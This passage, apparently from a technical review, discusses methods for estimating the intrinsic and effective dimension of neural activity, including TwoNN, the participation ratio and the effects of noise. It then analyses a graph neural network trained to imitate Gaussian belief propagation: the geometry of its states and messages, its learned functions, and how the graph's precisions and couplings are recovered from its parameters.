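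Jazayeri and Ostojic argue that extra dimensions let separate readouts extract different variables without interference. In the monkey motor cortex, for example, activity that prepares a movement and activity during the movement occupy perpendicular subspaces, which could keep preparation from triggering the movement too early. However, too many dimensions can make it harder to generalise to new situations. The proposal remains a hypothesis. Its proponents concede there is little direct evidence that the brain uses perpendicular linear readouts, and see no reason to assume linear readouts in higher brain areas.

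The intrinsic dimension also does not identify which variables the dimensions represent. When mice navigated, activity in the hippocampus and a neighbouring region had an intrinsic dimension of about 3, but only two of those dimensions corresponded to the animal's position.

Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The weak principle is that reducing the number of dimensions is a convenient way to make sense of complicated recordings. The strong principle is that the reduced description shows how the circuit computes. We can't decide between them from the number of dimensions alone, partly because there is no agreed definition of a low number. In a recording of about 10,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, 128 components accounted for about 86% of the variance. The researchers who made the recording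 took this as evidence of high-dimensional activity, while Humphries points out that 128 is only about 1% of the possible dimensions.

Humphries also treats the linear dimension as an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension, so that a low linear dimension would support the strong principle. The limit holds if the linear dimension counts every direction the manifold enters. But the participation ratio, or a count that stops at a fraction of the variance, can be lower than the intrinsic dimension, as the 10-by-1 rectangle shows. Even a correct low dimension would not show that the brain uses the low-dimensional description. The case is stronger for the head-direction system because there is also other evidence. In fruit flies, a ring of neurons sustains a bump of activity that moves round as the animal turns.

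### Counting neighbours instead of directions

Intrinsic dimension needs a different kind of measurement. Smoothly bending or stretching the manifold does not change it. *Accurate Estimation of the Intrinsic Dimension Using Graph Distances* describes this property for the closely related topological dimension. Most estimators use small neighbourhoods of points. Doubling the radius of a neighbourhood doubles the number of other points inside it on a curve, quadruples the number on a sheet, and in general multiplies it by 2 to the power *d*, where *d* is the intrinsic dimension.

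To estimate the correlation dimension, we calculate the fraction of all pairs of states that lie within a distance *r* of each other, plot its logarithm against the logarithm of *r*, and take the slope. The distances must be short enough for the manifold to look flat but long enough to include many pairs. This becomes difficult as the manifold's dimension *d* increases, because placing ten points along each direction takes 10 points on a curve but 10 billion in ten dimensions.

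Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, work with the distances to a point's nearest neighbours. Let $r_k$ be the distance to the *k*th nearest, and suppose that the points are spread evenly within the distance $r_K$. A neighbour inside that ball lies within a distance *r* with probability $(r/r_K)^d$, the smaller ball's share of the volume. It follows that the logarithm of $r_K/r$ has an average of 1/*d*. The estimate is the reciprocal of the average observed:

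$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\ln\frac{r_K}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

If the logarithms average 0.5, the local dimension is 2. *Disentangling density and geometry in weather regime dimensions using stochastic twins* applies the formula to states of the atmosphere, where a high local dimension can indicate less predictable weather.

A larger *K* makes the estimate steadier, but it also takes in more of the curvature and more variation in how densely the points lie. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, went to the other extreme with TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point. Let μ be the ratio of the second distance to the first, $r_2/r_1$. If the density is even out to the second neighbour, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius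 $r_2$. The ratio exceeds some value *m* only when the first neighbour lies within $r_2/m$, and that smaller ball has a fraction $m^{-d}$ of the volume. The probability of a ratio no larger than *m* is therefore

$$F(m) = 1 - m^{-d}$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$d = -\frac{\ln\left(1 - F(\mu)\right)}{\ln \mu}$$

Because the density has dropped out, the points can lie closer together in some regions than in others, as long as the density is nearly constant within each tiny neighbourhood.

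To apply the formula, we compute the ratio μ for every point and assign the *i*th smallest of the *N* ratios the value *F* = *i*/*N*. We plot −ln(1 − *F*) against ln μ and fit a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the estimate. Facco and colleagues leave out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few extreme ones can change the slope.

The formula also predicts the median ratio, which is 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a sheet and 1.07 in ten dimensions. High dimensions are hard to tell apart because their median ratios are all close to 1.

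In tests with 2,500 points, TwoNN gave 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces were joined to avoid edges, and 2.01 for a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. A Swiss roll about as wide as it is thick has an effective dimension close to 3. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many outlying points, TwoNN gave 6.05 using all the ratios and 22.16 after the largest 10% were discarded.

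### Noise and the question of scale

TwoNN uses the smallest distances in the data, which noise affects most. Points scattered slightly off a two-dimensional sheet still look two-dimensional while the gaps between neighbours are much wider than the scatter. Adding points shrinks the gaps until neighbours differ mainly by their scatter. The scatter has as many dimensions as the surrounding space, so collecting more data then makes the estimate worse.

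Facco and colleagues demonstrated this with 50,000 points on a plane and weak noise in 20 other directions. They computed the dimension for subsets of different sizes, since a smaller subset has wider gaps between points. The estimate stayed near 2 for subsets of around 1,000 points, rose for larger ones and fell towards 1 for very small ones. They recommend taking the height of such a plateau as the dimension. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends TwoNN to neighbours further away. The resulting estimator, Gride, is more robust to noise and gives the dimension as a function of scale without discarding any points.

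Chun and colleagues instead compute the participation ratio locally. For each state, they compute the participation ratio of the states inside a small ball around it, then average the results over all states. A small enough piece of a circle is nearly a straight line, so its participation ratio is close to 1. A round patch that fits inside the 10-by-1 rectangle has a participation ratio of 2. Using a small enough ball therefore corrects both errors from the start of this section.

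Small balls contain few states, so the local version needs the same sampling correction as the global one. It also weights distance off the local surface more heavily than distance along it, so that the ball mostly contains states that lie along the surface.

To test the method, Chun and colleagues simulated units whose activity was the sine of a random weighted sum of *d* input variables plus a random offset. The activities ranged from −1 to 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. TwoNN greatly overestimated *d*. The uncorrected local participation ratio was too low, while the corrected version approached *d* as the balls shrank. In recordings from the monkey visual cortex, the corrected estimate was again much smaller than TwoNN's, but the true dimension of those recordings is unknown.

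The simulation is good evidence that TwoNN is unreliable at this noise level, but the local method had an advantage because it can use repeated presentations to cancel noise, which TwoNN cannot do. The local method is slower, because it must compare all pairs of states and repeat the calculation for many radii. Overestimation is not unique to TwoNN. Jazayeri and Ostojic, citing *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings* (Altan, Solla and colleagues, 2021), warn that most methods seem to overestimate both the intrinsic and the embedding dimension of noisy data.

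Artificial networks can have the same problem even without noise. Suppose one main variable moves a network's states along a curve, while a dozen weak influences push them slightly off it. TwoNN would estimate a dimension of about 1 from a small sample and a much higher dimension from a large one. Neither estimate is wrong, since the weak influences are part of the network's activity. A single estimate is hard to interpret without its scale, so the useful result is the whole plot of dimension against scale.

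### When the points form no manifold

All of these estimators assume that the states are a random sample from a smooth set, but they give a number even when this is false. For instance, the mean local dimension might be 1.5 because half the states lie on a curve and half on a sheet.

Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, found a case where the assumption fails completely. They studied networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. On a clock with 47 hours, 40 + 10 = 3. In the known exact solutions, the network represents the 47 numbers as evenly spaced points on a circle. These points are the state *s*(θ) from the start of this section at 47 fixed angles, possibly with only some of the harmonics present.

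Rotating the clock by one hour moves every point to the position of the next, so all the points have identical surroundings. (Mathematicians call such a set an orbit of the rotations.) Each point's two nearest neighbours, one hour ahead and one hour behind, are the same distance away. The ratio of those distances, μ, is therefore 1 for every point, so its logarithm is zero and the TwoNN slope is 0/0.

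Adding a little random noise breaks the tie, but the resulting number is meaningless. Kam and colleagues compared the 47 points on a plain circle with 1,500 random points on a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which has an intrinsic dimension of 2.

| Size of the noise | TwoNN, 47 evenly spaced points | TwoNN, torus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 65 | 1.98 |
| 0.003 | 22 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 6.5 | 2.20 |
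| 0.03 | 2.2 | 2.87 |

For the evenly spaced points, the estimate is inversely proportional to the noise, because the noise moves each ratio away from 1 by a proportional amount and the logarithm of the ratio is in the denominator. The estimate does not plateau at any scale. The small number of points is not the cause, because 47 random points on a torus gave an average estimate of 2.01.

Kam and colleagues conclude that the intrinsic dimension of these solutions does not exist. Their proof covers only TwoNN, and whether the broader conclusion holds depends on what the points represent. If they are evenly spaced samples of a continuous heading, they come from a continuous circle, and sampling headings at random instead would let TwoNN find its dimension of 1. This doesn't work for modular addition, because its inputs are whole numbers and there are none between 3 and 4 to sample. The participation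 ratio is still well defined. It is 2 for the plain circle and 46 for the solution with all 23 available harmonics at equal strength, in which all points are equally far apart. But it measures how many directions the points occupy, so it doesn't show that a continuous variable exists.

TwoNN failed in the same way on trained networks. One network with 64 hidden units answered every test question correctly, but TwoNN gave its learned representations of the numbers a dimension of 68, which is impossible in a 64-dimensional space. Kam and colleagues recommend two checks before interpreting an estimate. The ratios should follow the spread the formula predicts instead of bunching at one value, and the estimate should hold steady when the scale changes, both of which are true for the torus.

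These checks also matter for ordinary recordings. Experimenters often choose evenly spaced stimuli, such as gratings at every ten degrees, and the responses can then form an orbit even though the underlying variable is continuous. Time steps can cause a similar problem. If a network's state moves along a smooth curve at a nearly constant speed, a state's two nearest neighbours are often the ones just before and after it, at almost equal distances, so TwoNN gives far too high a dimension. Taking one state at a random time from each of many independent runs removes this regularity.

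## A graph network trained on belief propagation: states by node, messages by edge

A low effective dimension is easier to interpret if we know in advance which quantities a network has to track. We know this for the graph network of Li and colleagues because they trained it to imitate belief propagation, a known algorithm that also sends messages along the edges of a graph. In *Inferring Inference*, Raju, Li and colleagues (2023), from the same group, propose that an algorithm of this kind is hidden in the joint activity of many neurons in the brain, with belief propagation among the candidates.

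### Belief propagation on a Gaussian model

Suppose three towns lie in a row along a road, and θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the amounts by which today's temperatures differ from the seasonal average. Neighbouring towns tend to be warm or cold together, so a thermometer in the first town is also evidence about the other two. A Gaussian model gives each combination of temperatures a probability

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i\theta_i^2 - \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\theta_i\theta_j + \sum_i b_i\theta_i\right)$$

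Precision is the reciprocal of variance, and the local precision $a_i$ is the precision that θᵢ would have if we knew all the other temperatures exactly. The coupling $J_{ij}$ links towns *i* and *j*, and a negative coupling makes their temperatures tend to agree. $b_i$ is the evidence from town *i* itself. It changes from day to day, while the precisions and couplings stay the same.

Let every local precision be 2, and let the coupling be −1 between adjacent towns and zero between the first and third. If only the first town reports warmth, with *b* = (4, 0, 0), the mean temperatures are 3, 2 and 1, which solve three linear equations, the first being 2θ₁ − θ₂ = 4. Bickson (2008), in *Gaussian Belief Propagation*, uses this equivalence in the other direction, to solve large systems of linear equations by passing messages.

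Belief propagation finds the means without collecting all the equations in one place. Each node repeatedly sends every neighbour a summary of the evidence on its own side. The message from town 2 to town 3 combines town 2's evidence with the message from town 1. It leaves out whatever came from town 3, because otherwise town 3's evidence would return to it and be counted twice.

In a Gaussian model, the message from node *j* to node *i* is a function of θᵢ with only two adjustable numbers, a precision $p_{ij}$ and a term $h_{ij}$ that carries the evidence:

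$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}p_{ij}\theta_i^2 + h_{ij}\theta_i\right)$$

To compute them, node *j* first adds up what it has, apart from the message from *i*:

$$q = a_j + \sum_{k \neq i} p_{jk}, \qquad g = b_j + \sum_{k \neq i} h_{jk}$$

The next step multiplies this by the coupling term and averages over all possible values of θⱼ, which is an integral with a known solution:

$$\int \exp\left(-J_{ij}\theta_i\theta_j - \frac{1}{2}q\theta_j^2 + g\theta_j\right)d\theta_j \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{(g - J_{ij}\theta_i)^2}{2q}\right)$$

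Expanding the square and matching the terms in θᵢ gives the new message:

$$p_{ij} = -\frac{J_{ij}^2}{q}, \qquad h_{ij} = -\frac{J_{ij}\,g}{q}$$

The precision in a message is negative because uncertainty about a neighbour makes θᵢ less certain than $a_i$ alone would suggest. Finally, each node adds all its incoming messages to its own numbers, and its mean is

$$\mu_i = \frac{b_i + \sum_j h_{ij}}{a_i + \sum_j p_{ij}}$$

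Bickson derives these updates step by step, and *Walk-Sums and Belief Propagation in Gaussian Graphical Models* (Malioutov, Johnson and Willsky, 2006) gives them in nearly the same form.

### The algorithm varies one number per edge

The evidence *b* appears in the equations for *g* and *h* but not in those for *q* and *p*, so the precisions take the same values in each round whatever the evidence. For the three towns, they stop changing after two rounds of messages. The final messages for two different days are as follows.

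| Message | Precision, both days | Evidence term, *b* = (4, 0, 0) | Evidence term, *b* = (8, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 to town 2 | −0.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Town 3 to town 2 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Town 2 to town 1 | −0.67 | 0.00 | 1.33 |
| Town 2 to town 3 | −0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

On the second day the means are 7, 6 and 5, but none of the precisions has changed. If we plot each message with its precision on the horizontal axis and its evidence term on the vertical axis, each edge's messages lie on their own vertical line. The messages of a single edge therefore have one dimension, while the messages of all edges together fill two. This prediction follows from the update equations, though Li and colleagues do not derive it.

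The prediction requires the precisions to converge, which they may not do on a graph with loops. Ortiz, Evans and Davison (2021), in *A visual introduction to Gaussian Belief Propagation*, explain that on a graph without loops, one sweep of messages out and back gives exact answers. With loops, evidence can travel round and return to its source, so the algorithm has to repeat its updates, with no guarantee that they will converge. Malioutov and colleagues studied a loop of four nodes with one diagonal, in which every linked pair had the same coupling strength *r*. The model describes a valid probability distribution for *r* up to 0.5, but the precisions converge only up to about 0.399.

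Once the precisions settle, the evidence terms follow a linear rule. They can still diverge, but Malioutov and colleagues found that enough damping, which mixes each new message with the old one, made them converge in every case they tried. Weiss and Freeman proved in *Correctness of Belief Propagation in Gaussian Graphical Models of Arbitrary Topology* (1999) that if the algorithm converges, its means are correct on any graph, though its variances generally are not.

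Li and colleagues trained their network to reproduce only the means, because the standard deviations quickly become constant. They give the constant as $1/\sqrt{a_i}$, which is right only for a node without couplings. In the example, town 2 has a variance of 1, but their formula gives 1/2. This error doesn't affect the experiment, because the standard deviations can be left out as long as they stop changing.

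### Training one network on 36 graphs

Li and colleagues generated 36 random Gaussian models, each with 12, 14, 16 or 18 variables. About 60% of the entries in each matrix of precisions and couplings were nonzero. They ran belief propagation 1,000 to 1,500 times on each model, for 80 to 120 steps per run. During a run, the evidence at each node stayed constant for a random period and then moved smoothly to a new value. Damping slowed the algorithm's response, so it spent much of each run adjusting rather than at rest, and random noise disturbed every update. The runs produced about 75 million data points, counting each variable at each step as one. They used 90% of these for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

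The network received the evidence $b_i^t$ at each node and had to output belief propagation's current mean $\mu_i^t$. It never received the precisions, the couplings or the algorithm's messages, so training did not directly require its own messages to resemble the algorithm's.

All 36 graphs shared the same functions and differed only in their structural parameters. Separating the functions from the parameters requires many nodes and edges with different properties. One huge graph would provide them, but a fully connected graph of that size takes a lot of compute to train. Training on many medium-sized graphs at once is equivalent to training on one huge graph made of disconnected pieces. Given their sizes, we expect the 36 graphs to have about 540 nodes and 7,700 directed edges in total.

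Li and colleagues compared many designs. One of the best used 12 numbers for each state and each message, with two structural parameters per node and two per edge. Its message function had a single hidden layer of 16 units, and its update function was a modified gated recurrent unit, a standard component that learns how much of the old state to keep. Every node exchanged messages with every other node in its graph, because the network had no information about which couplings were zero.

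On test data, this network's outputs accounted for 98.8% of the variance in the targets. They followed both the changes after each switch in the evidence and the resting values. The outputs were smoother than the targets because the targets contained the algorithm's noise and the network had none.

That fit is less impressive given that networks without messages reached an R² of 0.923. Li and colleagues had kept the couplings moderate to avoid numerical instability, so a node's own evidence largely determined its mean. Messages reduced the unexplained variance from 7.7% to 1.2%. A node's state mainly has to track one input number to do well on this task, so low-dimensional states alone are weak evidence that the network learned to combine information from different nodes.

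The messages are a better test, because they are useful only for the part of the task that involves other nodes. The design comparison already suggested that they did not need 12 numbers. The size of the message had no significant effect on the best fit, even when it was only two numbers. (The comparison is not a clean one, since the best networks with small and large messages also differed in their structural parameters.)

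### Pooled dimensions and separate paths

The states have an effective dimension of 1.74 when pooled across all nodes in all 36 graphs. Li and colleagues found 3.37 for the messages pooled across all edges. Both figures are far below the ambient dimension of 12, but the figure for messages is well above the one dimension per edge that belief propagation predicts, and above the two dimensions that the algorithm's own messages fill when pooled.

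Analysing each node or edge separately gives a different result. Li and colleagues plotted the vectors of one graph along the first two pooled principal components, colouring nodes by precision and edges by coupling. The states of each node lie close to a curved path, slightly apart from the paths of other nodes. The messages on each edge also follow their own path, and these paths differ in direction and midpoint. The aggregated messages lie close to a separate curved path for each node.

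In all three cases, one number is roughly enough to locate a vector once we know which node or edge it belongs to. Much of the pooled figure of 3.37 therefore comes from differences between edges, rather than from three independent quantities on each edge.

The evidence for these paths is mainly visual, and a plot of two components can hide variation in the other ten. If 12 components have an effective dimension of 3.37, at least 24% of the variance lies outside the first two. Effective dimensions for single nodes and edges would have shown how thin the paths are, but Li and colleagues report only the pooled ones. Other studies often compute effective dimension separately for subsets of the data. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), for example, computes the participation ratio for each class of input in a network's second-to-last layer.

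One-dimensional messages do not follow automatically from one-dimensional states. If the states at the two ends of an edge vary independently, the messages could spread over a two-dimensional sheet. In belief propagation, one number per node is enough to compute one number per edge. Let $H_i$ be the total evidence at node *i*, including all its messages. Once the algorithm has settled, solving the equations for the two messages on an edge together gives

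$$h_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}H_j - c_{ij}c_{ji}H_i}{1 - c_{ij}c_{ji}}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the constant $-J_{ij}/q$ for the message from *j* to *i*, and $c_{ji}$ is the one for the reverse direction. The message is thus a weighted difference of the totals at the two ends. Mapping two states to one path is what a network imitating this rule should do. However, Li and colleagues found that the learned messages depended mostly on the state at the sending end, which would keep them close to a single path in any case.

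The algorithm predicts how many numbers vary, but it doesn't predict curved paths. Its rule is linear once the precisions settle, so straight paths would be enough. Because the readout is linear, a state has to move in proportion to the mean along only one direction. It can curve in the others, and the network's nonlinear units make some curvature likely. Damping can also push states off a single path, because while the evidence is changing, a node may have to track its current mean separately from the lagging contribution of its neighbours.

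Finding one dimension per edge does not identify the algorithm either. The Jacobi method, a much older way to solve linear equations, repeatedly sets each mean to

$$\mu_i = \frac{b_i - \sum_j J_{ij}\mu_j}{a_i}$$

It also sends one number along each edge, $J_{ij}\mu_j$, and if it converges, it reaches the same means. Raju and colleagues built a simulated brain around an algorithm that also sends one number per edge, a refined form of mean-field inference for yes-or-no variables. They object that researchers often call reduced descriptions of neural activity interpretable just because they have fewer dimensions, and the same objection applies here. The one-dimensional messages are consistent with belief propagation, but only their content could distinguish it from the alternatives.

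### Variation within groups and between them

The gap between pooled and conditional results follows from a general rule about covariance. If the vectors fall into groups, such as all the messages on one edge, their total covariance matrix is a sum of two parts:

$$C = W + B$$

The pooled covariance *C* is the sum of a within-group part *W*, which is the average of the groups' own covariance matrices, and a between-group part *B*, which is the covariance of the group means. Pooled analysis computes the participation ratio of *C*, whereas conditional analysis computes it for each group's covariance separately. The pooled dimension can exceed that of every group if the groups vary in different directions or if their means are spread out.

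An example with two nodes shows both effects. Each node's state alternates between the two ends of a straight path, each two units from the midpoint, so the state has a variance of 4 along the path and an effective dimension of 1. The table gives the variances along two perpendicular axes.

| Arrangement of the two paths | Within groups | Between groups | Pooled effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
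| Parallel and coinciding | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Parallel, two units apart side by side | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 1.47 |
| Perpendicular, crossing at their midpoints | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| Perpendicular, midpoints four units apart along the first axis | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | 1.60 |

In the last row, separating the midpoints lowers the effective dimension, because it adds variance to one direction and leaves the other as it was. Amin (2026), in *Structure is in the zoom*, derives the exact condition. Let β be the total variance between groups divided by the total variance within them. Let *a* measure how strongly the vectors vary within groups along the directions in which the group means differ, with a value of 1 if this variation equals its variance-weighted average. Differences between the means lower the pooled effective dimension when

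$$\frac{\mathrm{PR}(W)}{\mathrm{PR}(B)} > 1 + \frac{2(1-a)}{\beta}$$

In the last row of the table, *a* and β are both 1, so the left side is 2, the right side is 1, and the condition holds. For the parallel paths side by side, *a* is 0 and β is 1/4, so the left side is 1, the right side is 9, and the offset raises the dimension.

Both outcomes occur in real data. Amin analysed recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching moving striped patterns, and grouped the responses by the patterns' direction of movement. In eight recordings made by imaging, the group means lay along directions in which the activity already varied strongly, and they lowered the effective dimension. In most of 32 other mice, recorded with electrodes, the means lay along directions in which the activity varied little, and they raised it. It's therefore plausible that the offsets between Li and colleagues' paths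 raised the pooled figure for messages, but we can't assume that they did.

### How closely the message paths are aligned

A simplified model shows what 3.37 could mean geometrically. Li and colleagues do not make this calculation. Suppose there are *K* edges, and the messages on each one vary along a straight path through a common midpoint, with the same variance *v*. If the unit vector $u_k$ points along the path of edge *k*, that edge's covariance matrix is $v\,u_k u_k^\top$, and the pooled covariance matrix is

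$$C = \frac{v}{K}\sum_k u_k u_k^\top$$

Its eigenvalues add up to *v*. The sum of their squares is

$$\frac{v^2}{K^2}\sum_k\sum_l (u_k \cdot u_l)^2$$

The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so this sum is *v*² times the mean squared cosine over all pairs of edges. Dividing the square of the first sum by the second cancels *v* and leaves

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\text{mean squared cosine}}$$

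An effective dimension of 3.37 then implies a mean squared cosine of 0.297. The typical cosine, its square root, is about 0.54, which corresponds to an angle of 57°. The effective dimension would be 1 if all the paths were parallel, and 12, its maximum, if they pointed in random directions in 12 dimensions, which would give a mean squared cosine of 1/12. Under this model, the message paths are far from parallel but much better aligned than random directions would be.

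The real messages break all three of the model's assumptions. Their paths are curved, so each has an effective dimension above 1. An evenly filled semicircle, for example, has an effective dimension of 1.37. Amin gives a version of the formula for groups of any dimension. It divides the dimension of one group by the average overlap between groups to get the pooled dimension for many groups. For straight paths, the overlap of two groups is the squared cosine of the angle between them. If every edge's path were a semicircle, a pooled dimension of 3.37 would imply an average overlap of 0.41 instead of 0.30, or a typical cosine of 0.64. Ignoring the curvature therefore makes the paths look less aligned than they are.

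The variances also differ across edges. About four in ten pairs of nodes had a coupling of zero, and belief propagation sends nothing between them. If the network learned this, its messages on those edges should hardly vary. The formula weights each pair of edges by the product of their variances, so the typical cosine would mostly describe edges between strongly coupled nodes.

The paths also have different midpoints, and these offsets alone could account for the whole figure. If all the paths were straight and parallel, with midpoints scattered evenly over the other 11 directions, the pooled effective dimension would be 3.37 when the offsets held about 47% of the total variance. Paths that share a midpoint and point in different directions could give the same value.

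Li and colleagues show in their plots that both direction and midpoint vary, but they don't report how much variance each accounts for. Computing the participation ratio of *W* alone would remove the offsets. The task doesn't require different directions, because in another network, which they trained without a penalty on its structural parameters, the paths ran parallel, much like the vertical lines of the algorithm's own messages.

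The straight-path model gives a typical cosine of 0.76 for the states, but it describes them poorly. The nodes' paths lie close together and curve in a similar way. This shared curve probably accounts for a good part of the 1.74, and the small separations between nodes probably account for some of the rest.

### Why the sum of many messages can stay on one path

Li and colleagues' finding that each node's aggregated messages lie close to a single path is harder to explain. Each aggregated message is the sum of 11 to 17 messages, one from every other node in the graph. If the arriving messages varied independently along straight paths, their covariance matrices would add up to the within-group part *W* for the edges that end at that node, apart from a constant factor. The aggregated messages would then have the same effective dimension as the pooled arriving messages with their offsets removed,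 which is between 2.8 and 3.0 for edges of equal variance and a typical cosine of 0.54.

The messages arriving at the same node may be much better aligned than those arriving at different nodes. A few strongly coupled neighbours may also supply most of the variance. Or the arriving messages may not vary independently, because each depends partly on the state of the receiving node. Once belief propagation has converged, the total $H_i$ at the receiving node enters every nonzero message with a negative sign. Because these shared parts vary together, the variance of their sum grows as *n*² for *n* similar messages, while the variance of the summed independent parts grows only as *n*. Even a weak dependence on the receiving node could therefore dominate a sum of 17 messages.

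Analyzing the messages separately for each receiving node would help to decide between these explanations. If the paths are aligned, the messages arriving at one node should have an effective dimension near 1 when pooled with their offsets removed. If the shared dependence is responsible, the pooled messages could still have an effective dimension of about 3 while their sum stays on one path.

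## Reading the learned rules and the hidden graph from the manifolds

If a node's states lie close to a single path, one coordinate nearly determines all 12 numbers in a state. Li and colleagues used this to plot the functions their network had learned. They replaced each state with its position along the first principal component of that node's states, and did the same for the messages on each edge and the aggregated messages at each node. This let them plot a function of several 12-number vectors as a two-dimensional heat map.

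### Heat maps of the update and message functions

The map of the update function shows how the state of one randomly chosen node changes over one time step. Its axes are the external input and the aggregated message, and the colour gives the change in state. The change is positive where the input is large and the message is small, and negative elsewhere. Li and colleagues conclude that the change in state encodes the difference between the aggregated message and the input.

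However, the map fits both belief propagation and the Jacobi method. Belief propagation adds the arriving evidence terms to the node's own evidence, while the Jacobi method subtracts its messages from it. The map can't distinguish the two because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing the message axis would turn the difference into a sum.

The map of the message function describes one randomly chosen edge. Its axes are the states at the two ends, and its colour shows the message. The message changes steadily in one direction as either state increases, but it depends mostly on the sender's state. Belief propagation behaves this way when couplings are weak. In the three-town example, the message from town 1 to town 2 settles at 0.75*H*₁ − 0.5*H*₂, where *H* is the total evidence at a town. The receiving town has two thirds as much influence as the sending town because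 the coupling is strong. In general, this fraction is the size of $c_{ji}$, the constant for the message in the reverse direction, and it shrinks as the coupling weakens.

A Jacobi message does not depend on the receiver, so the faint dependence on the receiving state is the most informative feature of the map. If this dependence grew with the coupling across edges, as $c_{ji}$ does, that would favour belief propagation over the Jacobi method. The map covers only one of roughly 7,700 edges, so it can't show whether it does.

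### What one coordinate can hide

The update function also depends on the node's current state, which has no axis on the map. Suppose each step moves the state halfway towards the sum of the input and the aggregated message. With an input of 4 and a message of −1, the state moves towards 3. A state of 0 rises by 1.5, a state of 3 doesn't change, and a state of 5 falls by 1. All three cases belong at the same point on the map, so the colour at that point depends on which states went into it.

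Projecting a curved path onto a straight line also distorts distances. If the states lie on a semicircle of radius 1, the first principal component runs parallel to its diameter. A step of 30° along the path changes the coordinate by 0.13 at the end of the semicircle and by 0.5 next to the middle, so a rule that is linear along the path would look nonlinear on the map. If the path bent further than a semicircle, two different states could have the same coordinate.

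Measuring distance along the path would avoid both problems. Another natural choice for the states is the linear readout, which converts each state into the network's estimate of the mean. An axis in those units would also have a definite sign.

### The graph translator

Besides the rules, the network learned structural parameters, two for each node and two for each edge. Li and colleagues plotted these parameters and found that the node parameters lie close to a curve, as do the edge parameters. A node's position along its curve changes smoothly with its local precision, and an edge's position changes smoothly with its coupling, although the network never received either quantity.

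They then trained a small network with two hidden layers, called a graph translator, to convert node parameters into precisions, and a second translator to convert edge parameters into couplings. They divided the graphs into training, validation and test sets, using the validation graphs only to decide when to stop training. Each translator saw the true values for a random 80% of the nodes or edges in the training and validation graphs. This limit imitates neuroscience, where measuring the strength of even one synapse is laborious.

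On the test graphs, the translators reached an R² of 0.946 for precision and 0.867 for coupling, so the typical errors are about 23% and 36% of the standard deviations of the true values. A true coupling is the same in both directions, but the network learned separate parameters for each direction, so the recovered couplings are not quite symmetric.

Li and colleagues also used the recovered couplings to predict which nodes are connected, counting a pair as connected if its coupling exceeds a threshold. This worked better than thresholding the correlation between the two nodes' activities, which can be high even for unconnected nodes because influence travels through intermediate ones. If the evidence in each of the three towns varies independently and by the same amount, the estimated means of towns 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.71, even though no coupling links them. The correlation for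 neighbouring towns is not much higher, at 0.87.

### Building a network for a new graph

Translators can also run in reverse, mapping the true precisions and couplings to structural parameters. These parameters, combined with the functions already learned, define a network for a graph without fitting any parameters to that graph's activity. Li and colleagues compared such networks with two controls on the test graphs.

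One control was a "colourless" network, which has no structural parameters. It can run on any graph, but it treats all nodes and edges alike, so it can't give a strongly coupled neighbour more weight than an uncoupled one. The other control used the structural parameters that training had found for the test graphs. The trained networks matched belief propagation best and the colourless ones worst. The translated networks fell in between, and their structural parameters were close to the trained ones.

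A translator learned on some graphs worked on others, which is good evidence that the parameters mean the same thing in every graph. However, the other graphs' structural parameters came from the original joint training, so the shared functions had apparently already adapted to them. A stricter test would leave some graphs out of the joint training.

Reverse translation works because the parameters lie on a curve, so each coupling corresponds to roughly one parameter vector. If edges with the same coupling had parameters scattered around a ring, a translator trained to minimise squared error would return their average. That average would lie in the empty middle of the ring, where the message function might behave quite differently.

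### A good fit without readable parameters

Li and colleagues penalized the squared size of the structural parameters during training. One of the best networks they found without this penalty had an R² of 0.989, against 0.988 for the network with it. The unpenalized network's states and messages were still low-dimensional, and its message paths were even more orderly. But its structural parameters nearly filled the space available to them, and plots of their principal components showed no clear relation to precision or coupling.

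Suppose, for example, that each edge has two parameters and the message function uses only their sum. Then (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all produce the same messages. Without a penalty, they give the same training loss, so edges with identical couplings can end up anywhere along a line. Across edges with different couplings, the parameters fill the plane, even though the messages depend on only one number per edge. The penalty is 2, 4 and 34 for the three pairs, so it favours (1, 1), and for any other sum it also favours two equal parameters. All the pairs then lie on one line, and the position along that line gives the sum.

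Low-dimensional activity therefore did not guarantee that the parameters could be read from it. The activity probably still contained information about the couplings, since the network's predictions depended on that information, but only the network's own message function could use it easily. A translator given enough known examples might have recovered some of it.

The control network differed from the original in more than the missing penalty. It had four parameters per node and eight per edge, and its message function had two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, instead of one layer of 16. More parameters allow more redundancy, and a larger function can use a more entangled encoding. Retraining the original design with the penalty set to zero would show how much of the difference is due to the penalty.

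*Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) supports the general point with calculations on simpler networks. These are linear recurrent networks, in which the units feed back into one another. The feedback weights come from two vectors, *u* and *v*, the input arrives through a vector *m*, and a vector *z* reads out the result. The state is always a weighted sum of *m* and *u*, so it stays in a plane. The four inner products of *z* and *v* with *m* and *u* determine how the two weights in that sum change and what the network outputs. Six other quantities, including the lengths of the vectors, affect neither.

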